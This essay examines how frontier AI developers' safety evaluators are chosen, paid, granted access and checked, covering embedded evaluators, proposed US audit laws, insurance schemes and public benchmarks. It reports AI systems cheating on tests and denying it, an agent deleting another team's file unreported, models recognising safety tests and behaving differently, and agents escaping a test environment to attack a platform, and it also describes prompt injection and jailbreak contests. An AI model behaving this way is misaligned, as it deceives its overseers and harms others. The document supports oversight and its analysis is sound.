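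| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Payment | Not clear | Not clear | None, but OpenAI covers computing |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training records and approved staff | A handful of models, and selected tests and records |
| What the developer can keep out of the report | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

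Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the aim is to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. The team will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice.

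METR's job at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest training run of one kind, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator has an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with a developer that might one day buy it.

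### Access on the developer's terms

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages.

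If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, so an engineer could not quietly report a problem this way. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo would need the system's records or OpenAI's confirmation before reporting it. The rule is sensible because an engineer may misremember, but it gives OpenAI a say over evidence that could embarrass it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, however, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain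 how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but it may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind the finding, which can leave readers with a conclusion they cannot check. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about that model. The unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the management will see it, but nobody outside the organisation will.

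Developers can affect the timing of a report too. Transluce must show OpenAI its report before release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. Security researchers routinely give software companies such a period so that the companies can repair a fault before criminals learn of it. A short, fixed delay does little harm, but a long one could matter a great deal because a report on a frontier model can be out of date within weeks.

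### What METR has published so far

Under these arrangements, the evaluator expects to publish whatever it finds, whereas a company that pays an ordinary auditor can often hide a bad result. But an evaluator that takes no money might still soften its findings to be invited back, because it needs access for its research and reputation. Transluce, for example, hopes to do a more complete assessment in early 2027, and the two sides have not settled its terms.

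In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe by automating AI research, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it (METR, 2026). METR later updated its review to reflect changes Anthropic planned to make, and published both versions with an account of the differences. Five months after the critical review, Anthropic gave METR more access than before.

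METR published another disagreement in November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An evaluator that feared losing its role would have been tempted to leave out the disagreement.

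METR may be an exception, however, because it is well known and a developer that dropped it after a critical report would attract attention. A less prominent evaluator could lose its access without anyone noticing, and evaluators that developers never invited have no record to examine.

The same work shows how much a right to redact can remove. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing but have to take METR's word for what it shows,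 and METR adds that much of it has several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's reason is credible because the assessment concerned how much AI speeds up the company's own research. But that reason is strongest for the evidence outsiders would most want to see.

Evaluators can partly make up for this by examining several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human knowledge or permission. Someone who has seen four developers' safeguards can tell when one developer's are unusually weak, just as a peer reviewer with five SOC 2 reports can notice copying that wouldn't be visible in a single report.

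### Illinois and the developer's own promises

Every arrangement so far lasts only as long as the developer wants it. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual third-party audits of large frontier developers from January 2028. The law also covers the auditor's competence, financial interests between the auditor and the developer, and publication. The auditor checks the developer's compliance, including with its own safety framework, which explains how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

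Such an audit has the same limit as a management-system certificate. Suppose one developer promises to run a trial with 500 volunteers before each release to see whether its model helps novices plan a biological attack. Another promises only to "consider relevant evidence". If the first runs its trial with 400 volunteers, the auditor should report a deviation. The second can get a clean report by discussing the evidence at a single meeting. A developer could therefore avoid reported deviations by promising less.

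Publication makes that response more awkward, because critics can compare developers' frameworks. Compliance is also fairly easy to check. Two honest auditors may disagree about whether a trial with 500 people is enough, but they should agree on whether it took place. This makes it harder for a lenient auditor to pass off leniency as a difference of judgement, so a developer has less to gain by shopping for one. The first audits in Illinois are more than a year away, so it is not yet known whether the auditors will be strict.

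### Two examinations in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would combine a compliance audit like the one in Illinois with a more ambitious examination for the largest companies. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan listed no later action as of early September. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

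An independent verification organisation (IVO) would conduct the larger examination. IVOs are private bodies that the Under Secretary for AI Security, an official in the Department of Commerce, would license to assess AI developers. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and sorts the developers of such models by size.

| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
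|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who examines | A competent third party, which needs no licence | A licensed IVO |
| Who hires the examiner | The developer | The developer |
| What the examiner judges | Whether the developer follows its framework | Whether the framework, governance and safeguards are good enough |
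| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| Can pay depend on the result? | No | The section on IVOs has no rule |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which passes it on | The developer and the government at the same time |

The largest developers would need both. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for every large developer's framework, so a promise to "consider relevant evidence" might not meet them. A developer that makes an important change to its framework would have to publish a justification within 30 days.

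The bill forbids a compliance auditor and the developer it audits to have a financial interest in each other, and forbids any payment that depends on the audit's result. That rules out the arrangement in the credit-rating model, where an agency earned its fee only by offering a rating the issuer liked. An auditor may still hope to be rehired the next year, and the audit section does not limit how many years an auditor may serve the same developer. The bill also does not define a financial interest. An ordinary audit fee evidently does not count as one, because the bill's next sentence allows it. It is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count, though such a contract can tempt an auditor far more than the audit fee does.

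Oddly, the bill has no similar rule on pay for IVOs, even though they make the more difficult and more valuable judgement. It does require the Under Secretary to write regulations on IVOs' conflicts of interest and to make them report their sources of funding, and those regulations could ban payment by result. An IVO's lead assessor must also sign a statement that the IVO is free from conflicts as the regulations define them, so the statement's value will depend on that definition.

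### Clauses that help an honest verifier

An IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. A developer could replace its IVO after a damaging report, but the government would already have that report, and the next IVO would have to explain any sudden improvement. Switching IVOs after a bad report would therefore be much less useful. A developer could still sound out several IVOs before hiring one, or argue with its IVO before the report is final.

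The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO how it will respond to any recommendations, and the IVO would have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate. If the IVO concludes that new information makes an earlier favourable finding invalid, it must report this within seven days. If it finds an imminent risk of catastrophe, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model's development or use. These duties address a weakness of ordinary certificates, which remain valid while the product changes.

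An IVO must also describe any important limits on its access. Developers that deny an IVO the access it reasonably needs face fines of up to $1 million a day. If OpenAI refuses a request from Transluce, Transluce can only publish the refusal.

The public would see a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. A developer could remove trade secrets and several other kinds of sensitive information, but would have to describe and justify each removal. The Under Secretary could see the full report and review any redaction that an official considered too broad. One office would receive every IVO's reports, so it could compare them, which individual customers of Delve's clients could not do.

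An IVO's strongest incentive to report problems is the risk of losing its licence, and with it its entire business. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models that the IVO verified turn out not to have had acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO can show that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception could also make IVOs too cautious. Adding a recommendation takes little effort and offers some protection against losing the licence, so reports may fill up with minor recommendations that obscure the serious ones.

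The threat of revocation deters an IVO from giving a false pass only if someone is likely to discover it. The bill lets the Under Secretary order an additional assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an earlier finding. This is better than waiting for a disaster, which may never happen even when the safeguards are bad. The additional assessments resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat, but the bill sets no minimum number and does not require a different IVO to do them.

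Suppose the Under Secretary has a different IVO repeat a random fifth of all assessments, the rate in Gujarat, and that a repeat always exposes a false pass. An IVO that files two false reports in a year then has a 36 per cent chance of being exposed. If it has four equally profitable clients, failing one would cost it a quarter of its future profit, so a 36 per cent risk of losing all of that profit should keep it honest. With only two clients, failing one would cost it half, and the same risk would be too low to deter it. Few companies meet the bill's revenue and spending thresholds, so some IVOs could realistically have only one or two clients.

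### Clauses that protect a careless one

An IVO would be immune from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, provided it held a licence at the time. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The person suing would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that followed its obligations and the regulations could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct.

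Carelessness alone would therefore never be grounds for suing an IVO. Even if an IVO knowingly approved a model with useless safeguards, and the model carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property without hurting anyone, the owners could not sue the IVO. In the earlier example of a certifier with 100 false passes, the prospect of $20 million in damages made honesty worthwhile. Immunity would remove that prospect, leaving the risk of losing its licence as almost the only incentive for an IVO to be honest.

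Some protection from liability is arguably reasonable, but a limit on damages would have provided it while leaving a careless IVO with something to lose. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. No small nonprofit could pay such a claim, and competent evaluators might refuse to take part if one honest mistake could ruin them. The bill also forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but the fines in that section apply only to developers, and an IVO that lied would instead face the loss of its licence.

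The standard is another weakness. An IVO must judge whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $100 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. On a simple reading, the safeguards are acceptable if the chance of catastrophe is below 10 per cent. One honest expert might estimate the chance at 2 per cent and another at 15, and nobody could easily prove either wrong. Many people would also reject a 9 per cent chance of a trillion-dollar disaster whatever the benefits, particularly if they received little of them.

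A developer could hire the more optimistic expert without corrupting anyone. Each IVO proposes its own tests and methods when it applies for a licence, and the Under Secretary approves them if they are adequate. Developers would then choose among approved methods as well as among firms. Minimum requirements for assessments would narrow the differences between methods, but the government would have to know enough about frontier models to set those requirements well.

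The threat of revocation could also become less believable if there were very few IVOs. If there were only two, the Under Secretary might hesitate to close one because the other might not have enough staff to take on its clients. The bill addresses part of this problem by requiring the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of IVOs, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

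### Approval as a legal advantage

Connecticut's SB 5 creates a smaller pilot, with up to five independent verifiers whose approval carries a legal benefit. An earlier California bill, SB 813, proposed the same kind of arrangement but failed. Private bodies recognized by the state would have certified AI systems, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves against lawsuits over harm those systems caused.

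These schemes give developers a reason to volunteer where no law compels them, but they also change who wants the credential most. Suppose a successful lawsuit would cost a developer $100 million, and approval would defeat it. Approval would be worth up to $1 million to a careful developer with a 1 per cent chance of such a lawsuit, and up to $10 million to a reckless one with a 10 per cent chance. If the examination is easy, the reckless developer will be keener to buy approval, as untrustworthy websites apparently were to buy TRUSTe's seal. The difference would shrink but not disappear if approval defeated only some claims, or if a court could set the protection aside when the evidence was strong.

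As with official bond ratings, a legal benefit can also keep a bad verifier in business, because a developer would want an approval that helped it in court even if its customers no longer trusted that approval. The state would then have to withdraw recognition from a verifier whose approvals proved worthless, since customers' distrust would no longer drive it out of business. With at most five verifiers, Connecticut could check each one closely, for instance by having a second verifier repeat some of its assessments. People who would rather rely on insurers dispute whether such verifiers are the right examiners, but a pilot could at least measure how often they pass a developer that should have failed.

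## Other ways to choose, pay and check AI auditors

The idea behind the FRONTIER Act's independent verification organisations (IVOs) is older than the bill. In April 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. Governments would set safety goals and license private regulators, which would compete over how to meet them. AI developers would have to pay these regulators for oversight. Supporters argue that legislators understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them do, and that rules fixed in advance cannot keep up with the technology.

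### Competing over methods or over verdicts

King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, defends the bill's version of this market. Each IVO would build a track record, and no developer would want one known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. The Department of Commerce could also revoke the licence of an IVO whose work was biased or shoddy.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law and AI, objects that IVOs have a financial reason to lower their standards if developers select and pay the IVOs that certify them. Developers have reason to complain about an IVO that is slow, incompetent or expensive. But a lenient IVO could be fast, cheap and technically excellent, and a developer with weak safeguards would have no reason to complain about it.

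Competition could still improve methods. If an IVO finds a way to check in two weeks what takes its rivals eight, it will win business and the public will lose nothing. But an IVO that finishes in two weeks by skipping the hard tests may win the same business.

The government is supposed to tell the two apart by their results, which is feasible for common harms. If a chatbot's bad advice about drug doses sends people to hospital every month, officials can compare the developers that each IVO oversees. Catastrophes are too rare for this comparison. A developer with a 1 per cent chance of causing one each year has a 95 per cent chance of getting through five years without one, and at 3 per cent a year the chance is still 86 per cent. Officials would therefore learn little about an IVO from five years without a catastrophe, and somebody would have to repeat a share of its assessments.

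King wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. An earlier draft of the bill would have given it $100 million a year. If CAISI supplied test methods that every IVO had to use, a developer would gain less by shopping among them.

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, defends them on different grounds. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom writer argues that an IVO would conduct "an independent crash test of the products themselves" as well as check whether a company had kept its promises. That would fix the weakness of compliance audits, which a developer can pass by promising little, but it does not answer the objection about hiring. The US government and an insurer-funded institute run America's best-known crash tests, and a carmaker cannot replace them with a more lenient tester.

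More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to frontier developers. They want evaluators that no developer owns or governs, that do no other significant business with the developer, and that accept no payment that depends on their findings. A developer could meet those three conditions and still choose its evaluator and pay it an ordinary fee. The signatories also ask each developer to bring in several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. This would probably do more than the three conditions to discourage developers from shopping for a friendly evaluator, at least where two evaluators examine the same risk, because a developer would have to find two friendly ones.

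### Changing who chooses and who pays

There are several alternatives to a market in which the developer picks its own verifier.

| | Who selects the examiner | Who pays | Who loses if the verdict is wrong | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed IVOs | The developer | The developer | The IVO, if it loses its licence | Developers pick optimistic IVOs |
| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers jointly, perhaps with donors | The assessor, if the fund stops hiring it | Contributors influence the fund |
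| Assignment by a public body | The public body | The developer, at a fixed rate | The auditor, if someone checks its work | Auditors with guaranteed work get careless |
| Mandatory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer, up to the policy's limit | The insurer cannot judge the risk |
| Government examination | The government | Taxpayers | Officials, if voters blame them | Too little expertise, or political pressure |

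*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes the pooled fund. Each leading company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When the paper was written, that spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each company would have paid about $10 million to $50 million. If a company's spending grew to $200 billion, it would pay $100 million.

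Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more, so even the smallest contribution could pay for several a year. The supply of qualified auditors would probably limit the number of audits before money did.

An independent nonprofit would run the fund, define who qualifies as an assessor and approve the methods. Assessors would have to move to a different company after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

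The contributors could still put pressure on the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, should bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. If five companies contributed equally and one threatened to leave after a harsh report, the fund could lose a fifth of its income, so its managers might quietly stop hiring assessors who write such reports. A law making contributions compulsory would remove this threat and prevent a company with something to hide from staying out.

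A public body could instead assign the auditor, as the researchers did in Gujarat, and charge the developer a fixed fee. The auditor would then lose neither its fee nor future work by failing a bad developer, so even a small chance of being caught passing one would be reason enough to report honestly, unless the developer offered a bribe.

Assignment alone does not make an auditor work hard, which is partly why the Gujarat reform included repeat measurements. Assigning auditors would also be difficult if there were very few of them. If one of three qualified firms used to advise the developer and another employed no biologists, the public body would have only one firm to assign. Developers may also reasonably worry about showing their most valuable secrets to a firm they did not choose. Officials could steer work towards political allies, though a public lottery among licensed firms would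 make that harder.

### Insurers with money at stake

The referee essay recommends mandatory liability insurance. An insurer that judged a developer too leniently would then lose its own money paying claims.

A post from the Institute for Law and AI explains why an insurer may care more about safety than its customer does. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the houses around it. Suppose this costs $5,000 and prevents $3,000 in expected damage to the owner's house and $4,000 to the neighbours' houses. The owner will not pay for it, but a company that insures the whole street might, because it would avoid $7,000 in expected claims. An AI developer is in the owner's position when most of the harm would fall on strangers. But its insurer would have a financial reason to prevent that harm only if the law made the developer pay for it, since otherwise the insurer would face no claims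 for it.

Insurers are not yet ready for this role. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers cannot see which models their customers run, how the customers govern them or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to verify their customers' security. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another insurer, Mosaic, said that people see the technology as too much of a "black box".

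Making insurance compulsory would not give insurers this information. Suppose every developer must carry $1 billion of cover. A careful developer has a 0.1 per cent chance of a full claim each year and a careless one has a 1 per cent chance, so their expected annual claims are $1 million and $10 million. An insurer that has equal numbers of each and cannot tell them apart must charge everyone at least $5.5 million to cover expected claims. If insurance were voluntary, the careful developer might drop out, like the owners of good cars in Akerlof's example. Compulsory insurance would keep it in the market, but it would pay five and a half times its expected claims, and being careful would not lower its premium.

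An insurer could insist on inspecting a developer before selling it a policy. It too would have to hire auditors to do this, but unlike the developer, it would lose money if they missed something.

Even a well-informed insurer has little reason to worry about losses beyond the policy's limit. If a policy covers up to $1 billion, the insurer loses no more from a $1 trillion catastrophe than from a $1 billion accident. Koivula and Tlaie add that AI risks may be systemic and global, unlike the local risks of driving, so many customers could make claims at once.

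Catastrophe bonds could raise more money from outside investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes a scheme in which a developer sells the bond through a separate legal entity, which holds the investors' money as collateral. The developer pays the investors regular interest, and they lose money if a defined AI catastrophe happens. The collateral would already be set aside, whereas a large enough disaster could bankrupt an insurer. But outside investors would probably know even less than an insurer about a developer's safeguards, and someone would have to define the catastrophe in advance.

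Rival developers are better informed. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make each developer partly liable for its peers' catastrophic failures, so that developers would monitor one another. They might set up a mutual insurer, as many of the largest US law firms have done. But if five developers split every loss equally, each pays only a fifth of the cost of its own accidents and has less reason to prevent them. Charging riskier members more would help, but the competitors would have to agree on which of them were riskier.

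### Government examiners

A government can also test the models itself. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute gave five frontier models a set of cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most did not acknowledge it when asked. A commercial tester hoping for more work from the developers would have found this result awkward to publish.

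Governments have their own reasons to be lenient, such as wanting AI companies to invest in their country. They may also struggle to hire enough people who understand the newest models. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they do not want the public to rely entirely on governments' expertise and speed. An examiner needs legal powers if a developer refuses to cooperate, and King points out that CAISI has no authority to regulate.

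### Four levels of assurance

Readers also need to know how closely the auditor looked, whoever hired them. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this. Each level adds to the auditor's access at the level below.

| | Access | Duration | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, records of its reasoning and a little non-public information | Usually a few weeks | Any deliberate concealment |
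| AAL-2, moderate | Samples of logs, computing records, internal safety documents, past incidents and staff across the company | At least several months, with some continuous monitoring | Hidden training runs and problems outside the sample |
| AAL-3, high | The inner workings of all models, and any system, process or decision | Continuous, over several years | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
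| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, computing hardware and premises at short notice | Continuous, with regular unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading detection |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly relies on what the company says. After three weeks of testing, it could reasonably conclude that it found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks whether staff followed the release procedure. This can expose carelessness and selective reporting, but the auditor still assumes that the company is not actively lying, which only the two highest levels are meant to detect.

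Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and that the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. When they wrote, AAL-3 appeared very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. AAL-4 would probably need government involvement, and they think it might eventually help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety.

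Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI are closer in duration to AAL-1, and Apollo Research's four months there are closer to AAL-2. But AAL-2 also includes access to whistleblowing channels, which Apollo's terms do not provide.

The rules on independence become stricter at higher levels. An AAL-1 auditor must make standard conflict-of-interest disclosures, while an AAL-3 auditor may not depend on a single client for revenue and must keep auditing strictly separate from consulting. But a short audit may need an independent auditor just as much as a long one, because an auditor who has seen little evidence has more room to give a generous verdict.

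Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI auditing. AVERI's funders include the grant-makers Halcyon Futures and Coefficient Giving, Fathom, and AIUC, which sells AI certification and insurance. Two of Brundage's co-authors work for AIUC and another works for Fathom. AIUC would presumably gain if more developers needed audits and insurance. Readers can judge whether the four levels make sense, but these ties give them more reason to be wary of the recommendation that every frontier developer be audited.

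### Public tests as sparring partners

In judo and jiu-jitsu, opponents who want to win can expose an undeserved belt. The nearest equivalent in AI is a test in which an outsider, not chosen by the developers, tests many developers' models and publishes every result, so that no developer can hide a bad score.

Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, launched a public record of such tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks and 78 model releases, though not every model has taken every test. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted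 a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

Twenty models took this test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 per cent, and Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0 to 19.5 per cent. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so the order of the models that cheated least is uncertain, but chance cannot explain the gap between the lowest and highest rates. A certificate for a developer's procedures would not show this gap.

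Models rank differently on different tests. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material an agent will read. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting this, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the worst. A buyer therefore needs the score for the risk that matters to them, which a single "safe" mark would not show.

Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Zico Kolter, one of its founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is a possible conflict of interest when an OpenAI model ranks first. Nvidia's model ranked last, though, even though Nvidia is working with Gray Swan on 12 more benchmarks. A second, unconnected tester is a better safeguard than any policy. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a nonprofit's own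 public ranking, which began in July and found a hundredfold gap between frontier models' safeguards.

Gray Swan's public contests are even more like sparring, because people compete for prizes by trying to break the models' safeguards. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8 per cent of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.3 per cent against the hardest model to break to 11.4 per cent against the easiest. Even a rate of 0.3 per cent offers limited protection from someone persistent. If attempts were independent, a person who made a thousand would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

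### What a test score can miss

*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the science of AI evaluation as well as about evaluators' independence, so a tester that takes no money from developers can still use a bad test.

Twenty-five scenarios cover very little of what agents do at work. If a model cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, its average cheating rate would be 0.8 per cent. A business whose work resembled that one scenario would see the model cheat much more often than that.

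Developers can also train a model to do well on a known test, as a student can rehearse the set moves for a belt exam. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. But to test a closed model, a tester normally has to send the items to the developer's servers, so their secrecy depends partly on the developer. If the test items are public, a model with internet access may also look up the answers. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, recorded three instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 solving tasks this way in a public set of 40 hacking exercises.

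The comparison with martial arts is weakest when a model recognises that someone is testing it. A judo player who knows that a contest counts towards a black belt may try harder, but still has to be able to throw the opponent, so the result is still good evidence of ability. A test for cheating measures conduct, and a model that behaves well during the test may not do so afterwards. OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a report from The Decoder listed by the news aggregator behind AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*.

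Suppose a model cheats in 20 per cent of real tasks, but recognises 90 per cent of tests and behaves well in those. It will cheat in only 2 per cent of tests. Another model that never recognises tests and cheats in 5 per cent of all tasks will look worse, although it cheats a quarter as often in real use. This is less of a problem in contests to break safeguards, because recognising an attack is part of the defence.

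Public tests also usually come after a model is released, which can be too late. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was working towards becoming an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the paper's conclusion, but the point about timing is sound.

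Evaluators inside a company can compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of what it does when staff use it, as Apollo plans to do at OpenAI. If the model cheated much more often in ordinary use than in tests, that would show the test scores were misleading. Public testers cannot make that comparison unless the developer gives them the records.
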